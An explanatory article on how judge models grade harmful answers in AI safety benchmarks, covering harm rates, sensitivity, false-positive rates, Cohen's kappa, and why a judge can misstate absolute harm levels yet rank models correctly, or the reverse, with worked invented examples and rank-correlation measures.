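# Judge model size, absolute harm rates and the ranking of models

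## What a judge model reports and what it is used for

A judge model is a language model that grades the answers of another language model, the target model. In safety testing, the judge usually reads a request and the target's answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. Developers, benchmark organisations and academic groups use judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. RAND, an American research institute, tried automated graders on four sets of open-ended tasks, including the safety benchmark HarmBench. Its best grader did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts and took several orders of magnitude less time and money.

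The saving raises a measurement problem. People who read the same answers may find a very different share of them harmful than the judge does, yet agree with it about which model is safer. In other cases, they find a similar share harmful but disagree with the judge about which model is safer. How much this matters depends on how someone uses the judge's output.

### From answers to a harm rate

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A benchmark supplies potentially harmful requests, the target model answers them, and a separate judge classifies each answer as harmful or not harmful. The share of answers judged harmful is the harm rate, which is the main result reported. In Zhang's experiment, six target models each answered the 400 HarmBench requests once. The requests covered subjects from chemical weapons to copyright.

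Judges come in several forms. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used a panel of seven, including two versions of Llama Guard (a classifier that Meta trained for safety labelling), general-purpose models given written instructions, and StrongREJECT, which scores answers on a continuous scale. To turn a score into a label, someone has to choose a threshold above which an answer counts as harmful.

The cutoff for counting an answer as harmful can change the harm rate considerably. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, took 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave under an automated attack and had a judge model score them from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as harmful gave a harm rate of 4.6%. Counting only the maximum score, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. With another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the rate varied only between 5.6%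 and 6.2%, because nearly all the scores were at the two ends of the scale.

Published reports give the result either as a harm rate, such as "attack success rate" or "unsafe rate", or as 100% minus the harm rate, such as "harmless response rate" or "safe completion rate". All of these rates depend on the requests as well as on the judge. The main safety test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of conversations in which earlier models did badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so a harm rate of 5% on such a test does not mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong.

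### One hundred answers, judged twice

Suppose a person and a judge model both label the same 100 answers. The numbers below are invented.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human: harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Human: safe | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The human harm rate is 20% and the judge's is 28%. Of the 20 answers that the person called harmful, the judge flagged 16, so its sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%. Of the 80 that the person called safe, it flagged 12, so its false-positive rate is 12/80, or 15%. Their labels match on 16 + 68 = 84 of the 100 answers, so the percent agreement is 84%.

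Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the judge flagged 28% of answers at random and the person 20%, both would label 5.6% of answers harmful (0.28 × 0.20) and 57.6% safe (0.72 × 0.80), so they would agree on 63.2%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.84 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632), or about 0.57. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means agreement on every answer. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) notes that 0.60 is a common minimum and that many texts recommend 0.80.

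Correcting for chance agreement matters because harmful answers are often rare. With 5 harmful answers in 100, a program that printed "safe" every time would agree with the human on 95% of them and have a kappa of 0. Real judges show a milder form of this gap. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of counselling by language models, the judge agreed with expert annotators on 78% to 87% of items, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all labels are the same, because a few disagreements can lower it sharply even though the raters agree on almost every item. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports percent agreement next to chance-corrected figures.

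Neither measure shows whether a judge errs more often by calling safe answers harmful or harmful answers safe. Showing this requires the full table of judge and human labels, which few papers print. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, is an exception. Annotators labelled 500 answers without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. The judge and the annotators agreed that 183 answers were harmful and 271 were safe; the judge alone flagged 43 as harmful, and the annotators alone flagged 3. This gives a sensitivity of 98%, a false-positive rate of 14% and a kappa of 0.81, which meets the stricter convention, but the judge's harm rate on this sample is 45%, compared with the annotators' 37%.

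A correct harm rate is weak evidence that the individual labels are correct, because opposite errors can cancel out. If the judge in the invented table had missed 4 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 4 safe ones, it would have reported the correct rate of 20%. With the threshold at 3, the 1-to-5 judge that Wan and colleagues tested gave the same harm rate as the human labels (4.6%), but the two disagreed on some answers, and kappa was 0.65.

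### Level, model ranking, within-model comparison

People use these numbers to learn three different things. The first is the *level*, or absolute harm rate, which matters when someone has fixed a limit in advance, as when a developer may decide to release a model only if its harm rate is below some threshold. In the AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking consortium, the top grade of "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses. Limits this low leave very little room for judge error. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200 would report a harm rate of 0.5%, five times the limit, for a model that never produced anything harmful.

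The *model ranking* is the order of several target models by harm rate. A hospital choosing between two chatbots needs the ranking, and it can use a judge that is too strict as long as the judge ranks the safer product first. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement among the decisions that evaluation reports inform. AILuminate's lower grades are also comparisons. For example, "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as a reference system.

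A fair ranking requires the same grader for all the models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping scoring criteria, rubrics and graders the same across models. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, and deals mostly with capability tests. OpenAI similarly warns that readers should generally not compare scores from its old and new system cards, because graders and policies change over time.

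Even when the same grader is used for both models, the comparison can be misleading. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated evaluators to the same set of answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3. Human labels gave the two models similar harm rates, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the moderation tool's gap remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The classifier had missed many of Llama-3's fake-news and fake-review answers, and the moderation tool had flagged Llama-3's refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. Which model a buyer considered safer could therefore have depended on which of the two results they saw.

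A *within-model comparison* tests one target model under two or more conditions to decide whether to keep a change. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives a harmless response rate of 96.34% for the model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product puts before every conversation) and 98.54% on the claude.ai website, which has one. The harm rate therefore falls from 3.66% to 1.46%. Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the prompt and encourages outside developers to add comparable safeguards. However, the prompt may not account for the whole difference, because the website figure covers only the model's "thinking" mode and the other figure averages over thinking and non-thinking use.

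The danger here is that the change affects the judge as well as the target. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that a new jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's refusals, may have a higher success rate only because it produces text that the judge wrongly flags. The same problem arises with defences. *SARSteer* argues that because its judge flags too much, the method's true benefit is, if anything, larger than reported. That holds only if the judge over-flags defended answers at least as often as undefended ones, which a single table pooling both cannot show.

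### Why human labels serve as the reference

A human label is the verdict of a person who has read the request and the answer and applied a written guideline. Two careful people often disagree. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labeled the same 1,050 answers from seven models. One called 161 harmful and the other 103, which gives harm rates of 15.3% and 9.8%. The judge model flagged 163 and agreed with the first annotator more closely (kappa 0.83) than the second annotator did (kappa 0.66).

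How much annotators disagree depends heavily on the material. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators labelled deliberately borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and reached a kappa of 0.55. The two annotators for *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, reached 0.82 to 0.89. Language models also disagree when used as annotators. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of items.

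Human labels are the reference mostly because people have to decide what counts as harmful, and a better instrument could not read that off the text. Wan and colleagues decided that for weapons and hacking requests, any response that complies by giving steps is harmful, even if the steps would fail, whereas a fake news story is harmful only if it could plausibly do damage. Other researchers could reasonably decide differently. A judge model is meant to apply such a decision at scale, and people can check whether it does by applying the same decision to a sample themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this check, on a representative sample, wherever a language model does the grading. Agreement between two judge models is no substitute, because both may make the same mistake.

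Pooling several people's labels also removes some of the noise. In *Paved with True Intents*, replacing a dataset's original labels with the new human ones raised the accuracy score of classifiers trained on the dataset from 0.800 to 0.811, even though agreement between individuals was moderate. This small gain suggests that the disagreement is not pure noise. However, human labels cannot establish a single exact harm rate. If one annotator's rate is 10% and another's is 15%, a judge that reports 13% is not demonstrably wrong, and a stronger judge could not settle which rate is correct.

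### Size is not strength

A judge model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Size is only a rough guide to a judge's strength, which is how well it separates harmful answers from safe ones, so replacing a poor judge with a bigger one may not help.

Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, before and after training it further on their own data. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier ranks harmful answers above safe ones across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would have scored about 0.04 on their data. The extra training raised Llama Guard's score from 0.25 to 0.89 without adding parameters. WildGuard, which is slightly smaller at 7 billion parameters, scored 0.62 before any extra training. The test labels came from another language model, Gemini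 3.1 Flash-Lite, so strictly these figures measure agreement with that model.

Swapping a small judge for a large one usually changes other things too, such as the judge's training and model family, which can also affect its labels. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three classifiers built for safety labelling and found pairwise kappas of 0.47 to 0.66. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. Of the six general-purpose judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, only Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers in areas such as financial advice unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice. This shows that it applied a different standard, not that it was a better or worse judge.

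The harm rate also depends on the prompt and the threshold. Zhang gave one judge model twelve differently worded instructions that shared the same definition of harm, and the harm rate of one target, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The order of the six targets mostly held, although models close together in the middle often changed places. A study that swaps judges without holding the prompt and threshold fixed cannot show that the difference is due to judge size.

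One comparison did hold the prompt fixed. While choosing a judge for *MUSE* (2026), a safety-testing platform, its developers ran GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 on the same 190 conversation turns. GPT-4o marked 12.1% as full compliance with the harmful request, and GPT-5.2 marked 4.7%. Without human labels, the comparison can't show whether GPT-5.2 corrected GPT-4o's errors or made new ones. Each rate also pools all six target models, so it can't show whether the two judges would rank those models differently. This leaves open whether a stronger judge brings the level closer to what people would report, and whether it keeps the comparisons that a weaker judge already had right.

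## Why level and order can come apart

The harm rate a judge reports depends on what fraction of the target model's answers are harmful, how often the judge misses a harmful answer, and how often it flags a safe one. A short formula connecting these quantities shows how a judge can overstate every model's harm rate and still rank the models correctly, and when the ranking will be wrong.

### From the true rate to the judged rate

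Let *p* be a target model's true harm rate, meaning here the share of its answers that human annotators would label harmful. Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. Harmful answers make up a share *p* of the total, and the judge flags a share *s* of them. Safe answers make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and the judge flags a share *f* of those. The judged harm rate, *q*, is the sum:

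*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

The invented table of 100 answers in the previous section had a true rate of 20%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 15%. The formula gives 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.28, which matches the 28 answers the judge flagged.

Epidemiologists have long used this relation for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives it for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) applies it to rates of policy violation. The graph of *q* against *p* is a straight line with slope *s* − *f*, known as Youden's index. The line starts at *f*, because a model that never produced anything harmful would still get a judged rate of *f*.

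### Constant error preserves the order

Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate for every model it grades. This is constant error. Subtracting model A's judged rate from model B's gives:

*q*(B) − *q*(A) = (*s* − *f*) × (*p*(B) − *p*(A))

If *s* is greater than *f*, so that the judge flags harmful answers more often than safe ones, the judged gap has the same sign as the true gap. The expected order is therefore always right, however wrong the level. A judge with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2 would report the following:

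| True harm rate | Judged harm rate | Judged ÷ true |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 23% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 26% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 32% | 1.6 |

This judge ranks the three models correctly but reports more than four times the true harm rate for the safest one. Dividing every judged rate by the same constant doesn't correct this, because the ratio of judged to true rate falls from 4.6 to 1.6 as harm becomes more common. For example, someone who checked the judge against human labels only on the model with a 20% true rate, then divided every judged rate by 1.6, would estimate the safest model's rate at about 14% instead of 5%. Inverting the formula recovers the true rates, but this requires human labels to find *s* and *f*.

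Within-model comparisons still show the direction of a change but greatly understate its size. If a new system prompt halved a model's true harm rate from 20% to 10%, the judged rate would fall from 32% to 26%, a cut of only 19%. The developer would rightly keep the prompt but would think it far less effective than it was. The true drop of 10 percentage points appears as a drop of 6 because Youden's index is 0.6.

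A single factor is enough when the judge makes almost no false positives, because *q* is then roughly *sp* and every rate shrinks in the same proportion. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) relies on this. Its judge looked for state-aligned answers, missed many of them, and had a false-positive rate of at most 1.5%. The paper therefore treats its overall rate of 10.91% as a minimum, but treats the odds ratios between conditions as reliable. For uncommon outcomes, these are close to ratios of rates. The argument gets weaker as the outcome gets rarer. In a condition with a true rate of 1%, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce more false flags than real ones.

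The formula describes expected rates, but any actual test also has sampling noise, which can more easily hide a gap that the judge's errors have shrunk. In the system prompt example, the developer would need about four and a half times as many answers to detect the improvement with this judge as with perfect labels. A judge with constant error can therefore still rank models with similar harm rates in the wrong order on a small test, though more answers would fix that.

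The guarantee also depends on having only two labels. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that with two labels, a better-than-chance judge with constant error is enough to recover the true order of the models. With three or more levels, such a judge is not enough, even with unlimited data. In an invented example, a judge gives answers a harm score of 1, 2 or 3, and its only error is to score 80% of the true 2s as 1. Model A's answers are all true 2s, while Model B's are 60% true 1s and 40% true 3s. By true average score, A is more harmful (2.0 against 1.8), but the judge gives A an average of 1.2 and B an average of 1.8. The order reverses even though the judge treats both models the same way, because it underscores only true 2s, and all of A's answers are 2s.

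### Differential error can reverse it

Error is differential when the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate changes with the model or condition. Each model then has its own line, and the lines can cross. Suppose A is truly safer than B and the judge has the same sensitivity for both. The judge reverses them when

*f*(A) × (1 − *p*(A)) − *f*(B) × (1 − *p*(B)) > *s* × (*p*(B) − *p*(A))

The ranking reverses only if the safer model's extra false alarms outnumber the other model's extra true detections. If the judge's sensitivity also differs between the models, the ranking reverses when *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*, calculated with the judge's error rates for each model, is larger for the safer model.

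Suppose models A and B have true harm rates of 5% and 10%, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both. The judge wrongly flags 15% of A's safe answers and 5% of B's. Perhaps A explains its refusals at length, and the judge reacts to the dangerous subject matter.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True harm rate | 5% | 10% |
| Harmful answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 4.5% | 9% |
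| Safe answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 14.25% | 4.5% |
| Judged harm rate | 18.75% | 13.5% |

The safer model now looks clearly worse. More answers would not help, since they would only make the wrong order look more certain.

A small difference in the judge's false-positive rates can reverse the order of the two models. If the rate is 5% for B, the order flips once the rate for A exceeds about 9.5%. A difference in sensitivity has to be much larger. If the false-positive rate is 5% for both models, the judge's sensitivity for B would have to fall from 90% to below 47.5% to reverse them.

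This happens because the formula multiplies the false-positive rate *f* by the share of safe answers and the sensitivity *s* by the share of harmful ones. At a true rate of 5%, one extra percentage point of false positives raises the judged rate by 0.95 points, while one extra point of sensitivity raises it by 0.05. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about the level, with the false-positive rate entering the relative error as *f* divided by the true rate. A judge that caught every harmful answer and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones would turn a true rate of 10% into a judged rate of 10.9%, and a true rate of 0.1% into about 1.1%, eleven times the true value.

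Even a good judge can raise more false alarms than correct warnings when errors are rare. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested whether judges could find deliberately planted clinical errors, such as wrong medication doses. If 5% of cases contained an error, 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. If 1% did, only 25% would be. The judge would then raise three false alarms for every correct warning, even though these figures imply that it wrongly flags at most about 3% of error-free cases.

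### Where differential error comes from

A judge's error rate can differ between models even when the judge isn't told which model it is grading, because the rate depends on the kind of answer and models give different kinds of answers. For example, a judge might wrongly flag 2% of plain refusals and 20% of safe answers that discuss a dangerous subject. If 90% of one model's safe answers are plain refusals and the rest discuss a dangerous subject, the judge's false-positive rate for that model is 3.8%. If another model's safe answers are split evenly between the two kinds, the rate is 11%.

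Wan and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2 and Llama-3 showed both forms of differential error. For Llama-3, the moderation tool had a higher false-positive rate and the HarmBench classifier had a lower sensitivity. A system prompt can cause the same problem within one model. If the prompt made the model explain risks before declining, the true harm rate could fall while the judged rate rose.

The clearest measured reversal of a ranking comes from outside safety. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges assess how two models reasoned about multiple-choice questions, with the final answer letter removed. The questions had known answers, so Fiedler could compare the judged rates with the models' true accuracy. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, put it 12.7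 and 11.5 points behind, respectively. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader who saw only the judged rates would have had good reason to trust the wrong ranking.

The error rates explain why. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 accepted 98% and 75%, even though it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3. Unlike in safety testing, the outcome being counted was common. About three-quarters of the answers were correct, so differences in sensitivity caused most of the distortion. A difference in how a judge treats the models' answers matters more when it affects the larger class of answers.

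In mathematics, the two models were practically tied (a true difference of 0.3 points), and neither judge's Youden's index differed clearly between them. The judges still put Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. When models are close, a difference in the judge's error rates that is too small to establish in a validation sample can still make one model appear better.

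How often differences in judge error change the ranking depends on how far apart the models are. Vossler and colleagues built a statistical model that let judges' errors vary between the models being ranked, and checked how much the estimated rankings changed. On three of five benchmarks, the new rankings had a correlation above 0.95 with the originals, where 1 would mean no change. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU-Pro when the permitted variation was largest. The models were close together on Omni-MATH but fell into clear tiers on MTBench, a conversation benchmark where the ranking was stable. None of the five benchmarks measured harm, and Vossler and colleagues assumed the variation in judge error rather than observing it. Still, the results suggest that such variation usually changes the order of closely ranked models before it reverses the order of models that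 are far apart.

### A correct level with the wrong order

In the previous section's example, the judge missed 4 of 20 harmful answers (*s* = 0.8) and wrongly flagged 4 of 80 safe ones (*f* = 0.05). These errors cancel only because the true rate is 20%. In general, they cancel when the true rate *p* = *f* / (1 − *s* + *f*). Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge reports too high a rate below this point and too low a rate above it. This judge would report 8.75% for a model with a true rate of 5%, and 35% for one with a true rate of 40%. If 20% of the answers in a validation sample were harmful, the judge's reported rate would therefore look perfect, but that accuracy would not carry over to safer models.

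*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether products or films recommended by a language model were in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so the 24 errors moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. The judge's error rate also varied from 2.3% on a film catalogue to 21.8% on Amazon's, so the small net error hid large differences between conditions.

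A judge's errors need not cancel, even partially. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For one of them, Fanar, the ratio was about fourteen to one or twenty to one, depending on the prompt, and about five to one when the prompt included worked examples. ChatGPT erred in the other direction. Averaging a few judges that err in opposite directions might produce a reasonably accurate harm rate, but it would reveal little about how any of them compares two models.

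Pooling several models makes it easier to miss a bad ranking. In the next invented example, the judge has a sensitivity of 50% for all three models, but its false-positive rate falls as the true harm rate rises.

| | Human harm rate | Judge's false-positive rate | Judged harm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 10% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Model B | 15% | 8.8% | 15% |
| Model C | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Average | 15% | | 15% |

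A judge model can match human annotators' average harm rate exactly and still rank the models in reverse order. A paper that compared only the pooled rates would report a perfect match.

A judge can also measure the gap between two models correctly by luck. Fiedler found that Gemma 4 underestimated both models' accuracy on engineering questions by about the same amount, so its reported gap of 1.2 percentage points equalled the true one. On law questions, Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracy but got the gap almost right. Neither result gives much reason to expect the judge to get the gap right for the next pair of models.

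### Moving the threshold

When a judge gives graded scores, a stricter threshold can lower *s* and *f* but cannot raise either. This can change the order of models as well as the level of their harm rates. Suppose a judge scores harm from 1 to 5. Model A often gives vague, partial help, while model B usually refuses but otherwise complies fully.

| Scores that count as harmful | Model A | Model B |
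|---|---:|---:|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 16% | 9% |
| 4 and 5 | 4% | 7% |
| 5 only | 1% | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 swaps the order of models A and B. Whether either order is wrong depends on whether the guideline for human annotators counts partial help as harmful. If it does, and the annotators' labels match the lowest threshold exactly, a threshold of 5 catches only 1 in 16 of A's harmful answers but 5 in 9 of B's, so the stricter threshold introduces differential error.

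A swap like this can reveal differential error even without human labels. Suppose that, among answers with the same human label, the judge's scores had the same distribution for both models. Every threshold would then give both models the same *s* and the same *f*, and the expected order could not change as long as *s* stayed above *f*. So if two models change places by more than sampling noise can explain, the error must be differential at one or both thresholds. The lack of a swap does not rule out differential error, because an order that stays the same at every threshold may be wrong at all of them.

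Changes to the judge's prompt can have the same effect. In *UDHRBench*, adding worked examples changed the balance between missed and false violations, much as a new threshold would. A similar shift may partly explain why models in the middle of Zhang's ranking changed places when the judge's instructions changed, though some of those swaps could be noise.

### Judges that share the target's mistakes

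*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that differential error occurs regularly when language models grade one another. The study used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Hugging Face's, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford University's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

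When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after controlling for whether they had the same developer. On Hugging Face, the leaderboard that gave parameter counts, models of similar size also shared more mistakes.

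Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for all the others. The judges were the most accurate models from each provider or architecture. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understate that of stronger ones.

In an invented example, a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, a weaker model gets 60 and a stronger model gets 90. Each model's correct answers overlap with the judge's as much as possible. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they choose the same option 60% of the time. The judge and the weaker model are both wrong on 20 questions and agree on 12 of them, so the judge credits the model with 72 correct answers instead of 60. The stronger model loses credit for 10 questions that it got right and the judge got wrong, but gains credit for 6 of the 10 that both got wrong, so it ends up with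 86 instead of 90.

The order stays the same, though the gap shrinks from 30 points to 14. Constant error would also raise low rates and lower high ones, so the pattern of inflation and deflation doesn't by itself prove that error is differential. The share of mistakes that two models had in common varied widely from pair to pair, which is stronger evidence. A judge accepts a wrong answer when it has made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate depends on which model it is grading. In the example, it accepts 30% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 60% of the stronger model's. A target that shared unusually many of the judge's mistakes, as models from the same provider tended to, could rank above a slightly more accurate model.

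This means that a more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes, but other accurate models are more likely to make the same ones. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to safety, because Kim and colleagues measured accuracy, not harm, and their judges never read a free-text answer or applied a rubric. A harm judge can recognise instructions for making a weapon without being able to write them. It could still make the same mistake as a target model, for instance if both lacked the information that a particular chemical was dangerous, but multiple-choice scores don't measure how common that is.

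### Whether better levels cost anything in order

The formula does not force a trade-off between level and order, since a judge that catches every harmful answer and flags no safe ones gets both right. Even with an imperfect judge, accurate levels help keep the order right, provided they are accurate for each model and not just on average. If every judged rate is within 2 percentage points of the true one, any two models more than 4 points apart will be ranked correctly. But a correct order does not guarantee accurate levels, as the judge that reported 23%, 26% and 32% showed.

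Improving a judge can still make the harm level it reports less accurate. If the judge whose errors cancelled at a true harm rate of 20% had its sensitivity raised from 80% to 95%, with its false-positive rate still at 5%, Youden's index would rise from 0.75 to 0.90. But the judge would now report a harm rate of 23%, because it would have fewer misses to offset its false alarms.

Collot and colleagues describe two judges that differ in a similar way. Both graded the same 1,000 answers, of which 83 were violations. Judge A found 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 other answers, while judge B found 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B's measured violation rate of 11.6% is much nearer the true 8.3% than judge A's 19.6%. Collot and colleagues prefer judge A for comparing models because its Youden's index is higher, at 0.61 against 0.49. Judge A does make the gap between two models about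 a quarter larger, but because it flags more answers, its counts also vary about a quarter more from one sample to the next. If each judge's error rates are the same for every model, the two judges should be about equally good at ordering models with harm rates near this one, and judge B also estimates the absolute rate more accurately.

The more serious risk is that a stronger judge improves unevenly. Suppose a weak judge has sensitivity *s* = 0.8 and false-positive rate *f* = 0.2 for two models with true harm rates of 5% and 10%. It reports 23% and 26%, which is the right order. A stronger judge raises *s* to 0.95 for both models and lowers *f* to 0.10 for the safer model and 0.03 for the other. It is more accurate on both models, and the rates it reports, 14.3% and 12.2%, are closer to the true ones, but they put the models in the wrong order. This example shows only that such a reversal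 is possible. Finding out how common it is requires studies that grade the same answers with judges of different strength and check the grades against human labels.

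## How agreement between rankings is measured

A judge model and human annotators each give a harm rate for every target model, so there are two rankings of the target models. Papers usually measure how similar these rankings are with a rank correlation. This correlation does not depend on the absolute harm rates, which makes it useful for studying order alone, but it is very imprecise when only a handful of models are ranked.

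### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Suppose human labels rank six models from 1 (safest) to 6 (most harmful), and a judge ranks the same models differently.

| Model | Human rank | Judge rank | Difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 26 |

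Spearman's rho uses the squared difference between each model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties, the formula is:

rho = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here rho is 1 − (6 × 26) / (6 × 35), or 0.26. Because the differences in rank are squared, one model that moves three places counts more than three models that move one place each. Model B accounts for 9 of the 26 in the sum of squared differences.

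Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if the humans and the judge agree on which model is safer, and discordant if they disagree. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs, the formula is:

tau = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Six models form 15 pairs. The judge agrees with the humans on 9 and disagrees on 6, so tau is (9 − 6)/15, or 0.20. Tau is easier to interpret than rho because the share of discordant pairs is (1 − tau)/2. A buyer who used the judge to pick the safer of two randomly chosen models from this set would be wrong 40% of the time. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho for the same two rankings, so a tau from one paper and a rho from another are not directly comparable.

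### Ties, several judges and Pearson's r

Both formulas assume that no two models tie, but ties are common when harm is rare. In another invented example, six models each answer 200 requests. Humans find 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5 harmful answers, and the judge flags 3, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 9. Three pairs of models have equal human counts, and one other pair has equal judge counts. Of the remaining 11 pairs, 10 are concordant and 1 is discordant.

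Dividing by all 15 pairs would give a tau of 0.60. The tie-corrected version, tau-b, removes each rater's ties from the denominator. If *P* is the total number of pairs, and *T*(H) and *T*(J) are the numbers of pairs tied by the humans and by the judge, then:

tau-b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*P* − *T*(H)) × (*P* − *T*(J)))

This gives 9 / √(12 × 14), or 0.69. Tau-b can reach 1 only if both raters tie the same models. A judge that got the other 12 pairs right but gave different ranks to the three models with no harmful answers would score 0.89. It could separate them only through false positives, so a buyer could learn nothing about harm from its order among those three. The three may still not be equally safe, because a model with a true harm rate of 0.5% would give no harmful answers in 200 more than a third of the time. For rho, the usual correction gives tied models the average of the ranks they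 share.

Kendall's W summarises agreement among several raters. If *m* raters each rank *n* models, and *S* is the sum of squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total, then:

W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

W runs from 0 to 1 and can be deceptively high when there are few raters. Treating the humans and the judge in the first table as two raters gives a W of 0.63, even though rho is only 0.26. The average rho between *m* raters is (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1), so with two raters, a W of 0.5 means no correlation.

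Pearson's r measures how closely the harm rates themselves follow a straight line. A judge whose error rates are the same for every model has an expected r of 1, however large those error rates are, as long as it flags harmful answers more often than safe ones. But one extreme model can produce a high r by itself. If the human harm rates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 40%, and the judge reports 5%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 40%, r is 0.98 even though the judge has reversed the order of the five safest models, while Spearman's rho is −0.14.

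### Measures that count errors in level

The simplest measure of level is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's rate and the human rate. The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation, or ICC, takes both level and order into account. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer it to Pearson's r because r ignores shifts in calibration. For one judge, one set of human rates and *n* models, the formula is:

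ICC = (*M*(models) − *M*(error)) / (*M*(models) + *M*(error) + (2/*n*)(*M*(raters) − *M*(error)))

Each *M* is a mean square from an analysis of variance. *M*(models) measures how much the rates differ between models, *M*(raters) how far the judge's average is from the human average, and *M*(error) the remaining variation. A judge that is too strict with every model increases *M*(raters), which appears only in the denominator, so the ICC falls.

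The next table compares two judges on the same three models. Judge X is the judge from the previous section with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate. Judge Y is made up for this comparison.

| | Human | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 5% | 23% | 12% |
| Model B | 10% | 26% | 11% |
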